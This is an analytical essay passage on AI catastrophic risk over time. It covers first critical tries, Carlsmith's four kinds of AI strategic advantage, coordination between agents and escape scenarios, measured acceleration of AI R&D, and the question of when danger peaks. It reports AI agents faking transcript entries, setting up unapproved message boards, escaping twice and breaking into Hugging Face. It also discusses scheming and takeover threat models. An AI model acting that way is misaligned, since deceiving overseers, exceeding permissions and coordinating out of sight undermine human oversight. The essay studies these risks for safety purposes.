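A commenter also noted that both sides in a war get only one attempt. Germany had one chance to carry out its plan to go through the Ardennes, and the plan worked. An AI system that tries to take over may likewise be doing so for the first time, and it might get caught. The lack of second chances does not determine which side will win, so Yudkowsky's pessimism must also rest on how difficult the task is and how much more capable than people he expects the AI to be.

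### Carlsmith's general points

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that the lack of a second chance is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. If someone buys a bottle of water and takes a sip, and the water contains a deadly poison, she will not live to learn from her mistake. Her sip is in that sense a critical try, but she has no reason to worry, because bottled water is so unlikely to be poisoned. The same goes for a small science experiment near a supervolcano, if the evidence shows that it is very unlikely to set off an eruption.

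Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, citing the Moon landing. They practise where less is at stake until they know enough to expect success. He takes the main worry about AI to be that such practice may not work. That claim needs its own defence, because it does not follow from a failure being final. He also notes that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI system trying to take over.

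Carlsmith's last point is that survival may depend on a fact that developers' skill does not affect, whereas the phrase "get it right" suggests that people will die unless they perform some difficult feat. Some researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims in order to gain power later. Carlsmith observes that scheming might not arise under ordinary training, in which case developers would survive without having discovered how to prevent it. They would still have taken an unacceptable risk if they went ahead without good evidence about whether it would arise.

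### Four ways AI systems could be in a position to win

Carlsmith says a critical try begins when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he distinguishes four types of this advantage. He counts copies of a model as a single agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome in the world, so one agent might be a million copies running at once.

| Type of advantage | What it means | What disaster requires | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
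|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from other AI agents | That agent tries | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordinated | A set of agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder to avoid than a unilateral advantage, because people will probably use AI agents to restrain other agents |
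| Short-term correlated | Nearly all humans would lose power if a set of agents all sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | All of them seek power within that short period | Even harder to avoid, because stopping agents from coordinating is not enough |
| Long-term correlated | Nearly all humans would lose power if a set of agents all sought it over a long period, even without coordinating | All of them seek power at some time during that long period | Easier to avoid than a short-term correlated advantage, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

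Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever being able to take over, by spreading power widely and improving defences as fast as AI systems improve. This would be difficult if one system could copy or improve itself very quickly, or started far ahead of the others.

Success there might make a coordinated takeover possible. If only a superintelligent security system can keep out a superintelligent hacker, and only AI-run armies can stand up to other AI-run armies, then no single system could take over alone, but the guards and the systems they guard against might be able to do so together. Carlsmith thinks this is likely eventually if AI development continues unabated. He thinks people could delay it by relying on tools that are not agents, technology whose workings they can check, or kinds of defence that are much easier than attack. They could also deny AI agents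 any private channel for making plans.

The July incident gives some idea of how hard that last measure would be, since OpenAI's agents set up message boards that nobody had approved, though they wrote in plain language that investigators could read. Two years before the incident, Carlsmith wrote that people had neglected research on how AI systems coordinate. He suggested that preventing coordination could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubted it would work on much more capable ones.

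Power-seeking by separate AI agents can be correlated even if the agents never communicate. Carlsmith describes one agent that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto computers in one country, and a second that does the same elsewhere without having heard of the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with one before the other begins, but if they are only days apart, people may fail to contain either. Many agents are unlikely to act at the same moment by chance, but a war or natural disaster could give them all the same opportunity. One agent's visible bid for power could also prompt others to join in, either to share the gains or because they expected a crackdown.

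The long-term correlated type is easier to prevent but would be more dangerous if it arose, because the agents would not need to act at nearly the same time. Carlsmith's four types do not cover the possibility that people lose meaningful control without any AI trying to take over.

One complication affects all four types. Carlsmith points out that an AI's ability to take over is a matter of degree, because any attempt would have some chance of success. Successive systems might have steadily better odds, with no clear moment when the critical try began. People might also not know that the critical try was happening. They might believe that a system was too weak to take over and rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a given use. If the safety case were wrong about the system's abilities, they would already be depending on the system's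 good behaviour without having checked it.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings of their answers, replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity and that people will have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he denied that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments before then, and he accused Yudkowsky of often conflating that claim with the need to succeed on the first critical try.

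Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot by trial and error. They could build small models of alignment failures and work toward standards for understanding a model's inner workings that nobody could yet meet. He worried more about institutions. Companies can probably build profitable AI products without solving alignment, so they may never face an obvious commercial failure that forces them to stop and solve it. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific one less.

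He also doubted that there would be one great leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. Developers could keep training and checking systems as capabilities gradually increased. By the time a system could overpower humanity with an exotic technology, people would already have seen other systems do something slightly less impressive. Christiano compared training to animal breeding. He thought that if people had bred humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, these traits would quite likely hold across the present range of human ability, but could plausibly break down somewhere far beyond it.

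Yudkowsky had argued that some problems would hide others, since an AI that learned to look safe might conceal every later problem from its makers. Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He argued that they will die if they fail to solve it, whatever else they have done, but that solving it would let them go on to study the other problems. The reply is good, but it assumes that researchers could tell whether they had solved the problem. A system that had become better at deceiving them might look the same as one that had stopped.

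Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that talk of a first critical try played down the importance of earlier trial and error. He thought AI systems might start trying to deceive people before they were any good at it, which would give people some chances to improve their methods. When Yudkowsky's essay revived the argument in 2026, Marks restated his position in the comments. He accepts that each level of AI ability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but he thinks work with weaker systems can reduce that chance substantially. Researchers can use them to study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and do some of the safety research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones.

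Yudkowsky answers that he never claimed people could learn nothing. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer. One of his defenders gave the example of Alice, who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. It does not help for Bob to tell her that selling paintings brings in money, because she already knows that and needs to know how much she will make.

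That is a fair defence of Yudkowsky against a misreading, and some critics did overstate his position, but he still has to answer Alice's question. Several commenters, including Marks, complained that the essay offers no way to estimate how much knowledge will transfer from weak systems to strong ones. Yudkowsky compares the change from today's AI to superintelligence with the change from NASA's test chambers to space, and says the change in AI will obviously be much larger. That seems right for a direct jump from today's systems to a superintelligence, but it is less obvious for the step from each system to the next, which is the comparison Christiano has in mind.

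### Christiano after the Hugging Face attack, and Irving's essay

Christiano's more recent lectures show what learning before the critical point can look like. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. According to a summary by his host, Rob Wiblin, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. Christiano does not think anyone can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

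This fits his earlier claim that people would learn a lot about alignment from experiments. They have learned, for example, that some popular methods do not work reliably. People can learn that a method is bad from a harmless failure, and they should be glad to learn it then. It is much harder to learn that a method will keep working on a system that could take over.

By Wiblin's account, Christiano also thinks that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Someone who expects lessons to transfer could argue that the attack was a rehearsal, and that people can now prepare for a real takeover attempt. Yudkowsky could reply that the rehearsal left out the hardest part, because the agents lacked exactly the motives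 that would have made them dangerous.

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes they will do better but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), an essay that TIME published on 3 October. Unlike Christiano's estimate, Irving's is for death rather than loss of power, and it does not assume that people build AI as quickly as they can.

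These figures are personal judgements, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against. They do show that someone can be very worried without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty. If the important questions will remain open until it is too late, as Irving's title states, people will have to decide whether to go ahead while reasonable estimates still differ widely.

### Several critical tries instead of one

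Carlsmith and Kokotajlo both think that other critical tries could follow the first, so surviving the "first critical try" would not guarantee people's safety. An AI system that had the chance to take over and did not might help build a more capable successor with different aims. Kokotajlo thinks there will probably be several critical tries during an intelligence explosion, until AI systems find an alignment method that works for all later generations.

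He illustrates the effect with a simple calculation. Suppose people have a two-thirds chance of getting through one critical try. If they face two, and the results are independent, the chance of getting through both is

(2/3) × (2/3) = 4/9,

so they fail with a probability of 5/9, or about 56%. With three tries the probability of failure would be 19/27, or about 70%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the same undiscovered flaw would decide every try, people who got through the first would get through them all, and the chance of failure would stay at one third. Learning between tries would also reduce the later risks. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race each other through an intelligence explosion, because he thinks that competition, secrecy and poor understanding would make each try much riskier than one in three.

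Mars Observer was lost before it reached Mars, while Viking 1 was lost after six years of good work on the surface, as engineers were trying to keep it going. An irreversible error therefore need not come early. On Yudkowsky's argument, there is a time before which AI cannot take over, but the claim that the danger falls quickly after that time needs another reason, such as a lasting solution to alignment.

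Kokotajlo suggests two ways to reduce the number of critical tries. One is to test systems in very realistic conditions and stop them from recognising the tests, so that the real attempt is less of a first. The other is to monitor systems, keep backups and reward AI systems that cooperate, so that one failure would not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's advice to keep any single system from being able to take over fits the second approach.

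### Evidence about how far lessons transfer

The dispute is mainly about how much people can learn from weaker systems, so the history of AI safety methods should be relevant. A developer could predict in writing how well its methods will work on its next model, then publish the result. If such predictions kept coming true, even as models gained new abilities, that would support Christiano and Marks's view that progress is gradual. If methods often failed without warning at each new level, that would support Yudkowsky's comparison with Mars Observer. One commenter cited forecasting research which suggests that we can learn something about almost any event from similar cases, however unusual it is. He asked whether safety staff at the leading companies think they learn a great deal from one model to the next. Their answer would be useful, though they have an obvious interest in saying yes.

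Marks expected AI systems to attempt deception before they were good at it. The July agents provide some support for this, since investigators later found transcript entries that the agents had faked. But people can count only the deceptions they discover, so these clumsy fakes don't show how much skilful deception there was.

Tools for reading a model's internal workings could help with this, because a system's thoughts might be harder to disguise than its behaviour. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in these tools, since they could reveal that something was going wrong while people could still stop it. Another commenter doubted that this would be enough, because a company that found a problem might carry on for fear that a rival would overtake it. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, though it gave up only that one release.

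A record of success with ten models in a row is good evidence about an eleventh that is only slightly more capable. It is weaker evidence about the first model that could expect to win if it turned against people, because that model would have a reason to misbehave that the others lacked. Gradual training, which Christiano relies on, makes the change in the model smaller but does not remove the change in its opportunities.

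But the change in opportunities might be gradual if Carlsmith is right that the odds of a successful takeover would rise from one system to the next. Some systems might then try while their chances were still poor, and people could learn from their failures. The agents of July were impatient and careless, and systems with either trait might give this kind of warning, but a system that waited until it was likely to win would not.

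## The first years after AGI: why danger might peak then, and why it might not

If there is a first critical try, the danger rises when it arrives. Someone who expects danger to peak in the first years after AGI has to explain both why those years would be more dangerous than the years before and why later years would be safer. Most arguments for a peak account for the rise in danger much better than the later fall.

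The case for an early peak in danger starts with AI systems doing AI research. If they can do most of the work of building their successors, each generation should arrive sooner than the last and do more of the work on the next. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and Good expected it to cause an intelligence explosion. For decades people could argue about it only with thought experiments, but in the autumn of 2026 outside researchers looked for it inside a leading AI company.

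### How fast research was moving at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated research, which the company reaches when AI speeds up its work enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. But Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in a private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two.

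METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reading internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks and covers models Anthropic had not released. Figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show that the size of the speed-up depends considerably on how it is calculated.

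| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Scores of models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

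A faster pace does not prove that AI is the cause. Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* warned that one impressive model might reflect an unusually large increase in computing power. METR is confident that such an increase does not explain the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but it calls this substantially uncertain.

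Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. Those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. People tend to overestimate such gains. The Decoder reports that in a March survey the typical employee estimated a fourfold gain from an earlier model, and that Anthropic thought the real number was a bit lower.

Even an accurate twelvefold figure would be compatible with a mere doubling of progress. Suppose that a share s of the time needed to improve a model goes on things AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, and that AI does everything else k times faster. The overall speed-up is then

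1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If s is one half and k is 12, this comes to about 1.8, and it can never exceed 2 however large k becomes. Thomas Kwa, whose analysis others at METR dispute, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time and the rest of the work had been a strict bottleneck, they could not have produced more than twice as much code. So either the rest of the work was much less of a constraint, or a lot of the extra code had little value. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

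METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress. This may be the most important finding for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, but outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by saying that the details would show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply). His worry is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations.

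Humans also still directed the research. McCandlish wrote that, based on METR's findings, AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. AI assistants can double a company's speed without being able to design their successors unaided, and they might go on helping for years without gaining that ability.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR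 agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

The pace surprised some well-informed people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. It is fair to conclude that AI is already speeding up AI research at one company, but it is much less clear whether this will lead to further speed-ups.

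### Less time between human-level and far stronger systems

The most common reason for expecting danger to peak just after AGI arrives is that people might have only a short time between the first AI systems that match human researchers and systems far beyond them.

Suppose each advance in capability takes 24 months at the old pace, and developers need four months to test a model and repair its faults. They have 20 months to spare. At twice the pace they have eight, and at four times the pace they have two. At eight times the pace the next advance arrives after three months, before they have finished testing and repairing the last model. They might then use a model they have not finished checking to build the next one.

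This assumes that progress stays fast after AI reaches the human level, and that safety work does not speed up as much as everything else. The second assumption may be wrong, because AI systems can also write tests, search for software flaws and study other models. But some checks can't be sped up, since a fault that appears only after three months of use takes three months to find. People will also need some way to trust the AI systems that do the checking. Christiano told reporters in October that he expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow, so they will have to rely on AI to review AI (BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*).

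The danger would fall if progress slowed and safety work caught up. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano thinks the present pace cannot last indefinitely, but he sees no real evidence that it will slow within four years and considers another ten years of progress reasonably likely. If he is right, the dangerous period might last closer to a decade than a year or two.

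### Safety methods that have little experience behind them

Even without an intelligence explosion, the early years could be dangerous because people will be using their safety methods on very capable systems for the first time. Christiano expects training on human ratings, which he helped invent, to eventually stop working. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a replacement, but he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

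People expect danger to peak just after AGI arrives because most technologies become safer as they mature. The first users of a safety method find its faults, engineers correct them, and later users are safer. For this to happen with AI, the early faults must be survivable, and the lessons must still apply to later systems. If every generation of AI differs from the last in ways that matter for safety, safety methods will be effectively untested on each one. The danger would then stay high until capabilities stopped rising or someone found a method that worked at every level of capability.

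Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much the lessons from earlier systems transfer to later ones. Even if they had agreed, that would not settle when the danger is greatest. People might learn a great deal from each generation and still face constant danger if the systems became harder to control as quickly as people became better at controlling them.

### Companies that cannot afford to wait

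Competition could make the first years after AGI more dangerous by discouraging developers from taking time to make their systems safe. This assumes that several developers are at a similar stage, that each expects to lose something important by coming second, and that haste reduces safety. A developer that is three years ahead, rather than three weeks, could spend a year on safety research and keep its lead.

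Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has accepted a large part of this argument. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for capabilities to improve more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His first concern was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. He also pointed to the Hugging Face attack and argued that more capable systems behaving similarly could do far more harm. He did not want a halt, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, it might have to meet specific safety conditions before its developer could take it further. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while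 Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was going faster than ever by METR's measure. On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which explained in more detail what slowing down would mean. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and planned to add more than 100 others.

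For now, Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver should stop. He now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50. If an intelligence explosion produced six more generations of models, as Häggström imagines, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total.

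The example does show how strong the pressure is. Amodei believes that developers should slow down, and he can delay his own company's work, but he also thinks that authoritarian states must not reach AGI first. A company in that position will tend to choose precautions that barely reduce its lead.

Competition can also improve safety. Amodei describes asking people who take jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them. He claims that other companies soon become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this is useful but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate, so competition to match them does not reassure him much.

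The danger from competition would fall if the competition ended. Rivals might agree on limits that each could verify, or one developer might gain an unbeatable lead, though that would replace the danger of haste with the danger of concentrated power. The race could also continue after AGI, as companies and countries competed to build still stronger systems, in which case competition would not cause the danger to peak in the first years.

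### Dangerous technologies found faster than defences

The first three reasons would matter little if people could rely on AI systems never to turn against them, but a fourth would still matter. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) worries most that superintelligence would discover simple, cheap and extremely destructive technologies, which he calls "recipes for ruin". An obedient AI system could make such a discovery for a legitimate purpose, and someone else could misuse it.

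Nielsen argues that deep knowledge can be used for both good and harm. For example, scientists who design viruses to deliver gene therapies have to learn to control how viruses spread and evade the immune system. The same knowledge would help someone make a virus more dangerous. Developers can add safeguards to AI models for biology, but Nielsen considers the current ones fragile. Evo 2 was trained on about 128,000 genomes, but its developers left out the viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. As a result, the model is very poor at designing human viruses. Nielsen thinks that anyone with the right data could quickly undo this with further training, because the developers released the model openly.

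Nielsen expects AI to discover threats faster than societies can defend against them, because defence often depends on institutions. A superintelligence might find new threats ten or a hundred times faster than people do, but governments would not pass laws or rebuild hospitals a hundred times faster. His argument assumes that such threats exist, that AI will find them before people have prepared, and that knowing about a threat is not enough to stop it. He thinks it very likely that cheap recipes for ruin exist, but admits that people with different backgrounds have very different intuitions about this. There seems to be too little evidence to say who is right.

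The essay also contains the best available reply. Nielsen points out that people deal with fire by building with materials that resist it, installing alarms and enforcing building codes, rather than by making matches safe. In the United States this cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Something similar might work against engineered diseases. High-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property, so a frightened rich country might be able to protect many of its buildings. A more speculative idea is a wearable device that would detect a new threat and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time.

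These defences would take years to install but would keep working afterwards. The danger would therefore peak between the discovery of a threat and the completion of the defence against it. But it would persist if new threats kept appearing faster than people could build defences, or if some threats had no defence. Nielsen notes that no country has used nuclear weapons in war for 81 years, but he warns against taking this to mean that the nuclear threat is over.

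### Early decisions about who is in control

The last reason is that some choices might be hard to change later. Somebody will have to decide who may give orders to the first very powerful AI systems, what those systems must refuse to do, and who can replace the people in charge. A bad arrangement might last because it also determines who can change it and how.

Human institutions have usually been vulnerable because they depend on people. A dictator, for example, needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom may refuse an order, retire or change sides. AI systems that did all this work and obeyed only the dictator would remove that vulnerability. Such an arrangement could be a disabling error even if the AI systems did exactly what the dictator wanted.

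The argument that danger will peak just after AGI arrives assumes that early choices will determine later ones, which is not true of most decisions. A company can withdraw a model, and a legislature can repeal a law. Early choices would be harder to reverse if one group gained a decisive lead or if societies came to depend on a system they could not turn off, and easier to reverse if several independent groups kept enough power to object. Danger might also not peak early if people lost their influence through many small decisions, none of which seemed important at the time.

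Risk might fall once people have settled who is in control, because by then they will have either made a lasting mistake or avoided it. Lower risk would not necessarily mean a good outcome, since a permanent dictatorship would also end the uncertainty.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote on X on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving and that what humanity did over the next year would greatly affect its future. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as rejecting a "handover" of society to AI. He thought a future that gave everyone more power over their own lives was possible, but only if the whole industry changed course. He found it hard to imagine people controlling unlimited recursive self-improvement or a system a thousand times more capable than they are.

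Wang's post supports the claim that early choices matter, but it gives little reason to expect the danger to fall afterwards. If nobody could control a vastly superior system, the risk would last as long as the system existed. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to intervene (Common Dreams). Wang did note that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

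### Christiano's numbers

Christiano has given unusually specific estimates, which have changed over time. Longterm Wiki records that in 2023 he put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This figure included takeovers as well as wars and other disasters during a period of very fast change. It is one of the clearest statements of the view that risk is concentrated just after powerful AI arrives, although he gave no matching figure for the decades that follow.

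Christiano expected that decade to begin fairly late. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel lists Christiano's estimates at the time as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, and calls these timelines relatively modest.

By September 2026, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three (Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026)). These estimates imply that the risk rises after the first year, to an average of about 6% in each of the next two years if no catastrophe has happened by then. They cover only three years, so they don't show when the risk would peak.

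In the first of his Hinton Lectures, on 9 November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months but placed much of it further out. He stressed that this was a subjective opinion, not based on a mathematical model.

Christiano grew more concerned because AI was improving quickly. By November, AI systems did an acceptable job on around 40% of a set of freelance tasks that take people about ten hours, up from under 2% a year earlier. He also thought that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than it had in the previous decade. If the same thing happened in machine learning, AI research could speed up abruptly. Over two months, he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data.

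Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research. A mathematician can often check a proof without running an experiment, whereas a new training method may need weeks on thousands of expensive chips. Christiano acknowledges that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but replies that companies are investing much more money and attention in it. Wang said that AI research was much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have solved with Claude (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)). Common Dreams described the claimed proof as unverified at the time. Even if the proof is correct, AI research could be less intellectually demanding and still take longer.

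In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk from building AI depends on how developers and societies behave, and he rejects comparing it to a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Christiano would probably agree, since his estimate of the risk is much higher if people build AI as fast as they can. An estimate for the next three years is therefore partly a forecast of what people will decide to do.

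### AGI as one point in a series

The case against a peak often begins by denying that AGI is a distinct event. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, with systems going from solving toy problems to changing the world, but had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this newer view, people can learn how to make each system safe by releasing and studying the one before it, whereas with a sudden arrival they could only practice beforehand.

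This is a good reason not to expect danger to jump on the day somebody announces AGI. But gradual progress can still be fast, and danger can peak without a sudden jump. METR found fast, gradual progress of this kind, in which the rate of improvement roughly doubled without any single dramatic invention. OpenAI's position holds only if each step is small and slow enough for people to apply what they learned from the last one. The agents' second escape in July 2026 shows that OpenAI could not always apply such lessons in time, even with its existing systems.

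Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend a stronger version of gradualism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes could kill people. Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity until owners had rearranged their buildings and work around it. On this view, AI could exceed human ability in a laboratory long before it had much power in the world, and society would have time to correct its errors.

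They also doubt that anyone would give a system great power before it had proved reliable in less important work. This is a strong point about hospitals, courts and power stations, where regulators and managers have to give permission, but a weaker one about systems that can take power without it. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, where nobody had decided to adopt them.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives another reply, which is that companies adopt computers slowly partly because they have to hire specialists to install and secure them. A sufficiently capable AI system could do that work itself, and could even train the employees who would use it. The essay still considers regulation a very strong reason to expect delay. That seems right, because even if an AI system writes a licence application overnight, the regulator will take just as long to read it.

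In his post, Wang unintentionally conceded a point to the slow view by writing that models no longer lacked intelligence but still lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Narayanan and Kapoor see largely the same obstacles but expect them to take a long time to overcome, whereas Wang thinks AI will soon provide what is missing.

Slow diffusion offers the least protection in AI research. An AI company can use its own model as soon as it finishes training, without persuading a customer or waiting for a regulator, unless it accepts a waiting period such as Anthropic's. AI could therefore reach the research threshold years before it has changed most offices. A few laboratories would then have very capable systems before anyone had updated the defences.

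### Dangers that do not wait for AGI, and defences that improve

Danger can peak after AGI only if the earlier dangers are also smaller. Nielsen thinks it is already plausible, in 2026, that fairly small groups could use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction. AI tools that are superhuman only at biology or hacking could add to this threat without meeting any definition of AGI. Some critics of Wang's post thought it distracted people from present harms. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and blamed the people who control the technology. As Common Dreams points out, governments can already use AI for mass surveillance, manipulation of opinion and automated warfare.

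These dangers would be reasons to start work now even if AGI were far away. But AGI could make all of them worse, so the danger may not stay level. A laboratory's weak security is already a problem when hackers are human, and it would be a bigger one if they were AI systems working without rest in thousands of copies.

The evidence does point to a later date for loss of control. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, concludes that current systems do not evade monitoring, plan over long periods or resist shutdown well enough to cause it. If that is right, the hazard rate for this kind of catastrophe has been very low so far, and any peak is still to come. But the summer's attacks showed early forms of some of the relevant skills, so the report's conclusion may soon be out of date.

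The most hopeful argument is that AI improves defence as well as attack. Defenders can use it to fix software flaws before anyone exploits them, detect new diseases earlier and monitor other AI systems. They can also start before the public has the same tools. Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 internal security problems as part of its slowdown. This is encouraging, but it also shows how many problems one of the most safety-conscious companies had.

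Defence will probably keep up better in some fields than in others. A software company can patch millions of computers in a day if their owners accept the update, but refitting the ventilation in every building would take much longer. Being ahead on average would not be enough if one successful attack in the slowest field could do irreversible harm.

### Observations that would favour each side

The clearest test is how METR's figure changes as models improve. If AI research accelerates itself, the pace at Anthropic should rise well above twice the old rate as stronger models take over more of the work. If experiments, computing power or human judgement limit the whole process, the pace should level off near its present value, even as employees report ever larger gains in their own productivity. Repeating the measurement across several companies would also help, since the figure for all developers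 was only 1.4.

People who expect a dangerous shortage of time should be able to show that developers are finding serious faults in models that have already helped build their successors. Their opponents could show that AI tools are shortening safety tests as quickly as development. Companies could publish the relevant dates without revealing how they train their models.

Researchers could test the slow-diffusion argument by measuring how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to depend on a new AI ability after it is developed in the laboratory. Delays of ten years would support Narayanan and Kapoor, provided that AI systems were not breaking into those institutions. To test whether defence can keep up with attack, researchers could compare how long attackers take to exploit a new weakness with how long defenders take to close it, separately for software and biology.

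A fall in danger would be the hardest thing to observe. One encouraging sign would be that several generations of increasingly capable systems exceeded their permissions less and less often, while outside evaluators were free to look for hidden violations. This record would be more convincing if the evaluators could also explain why the newer systems behaved better, because systems waiting for a better opportunity to exceed their permissions could produce the same record.

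## Models of risk over time and of when to launch

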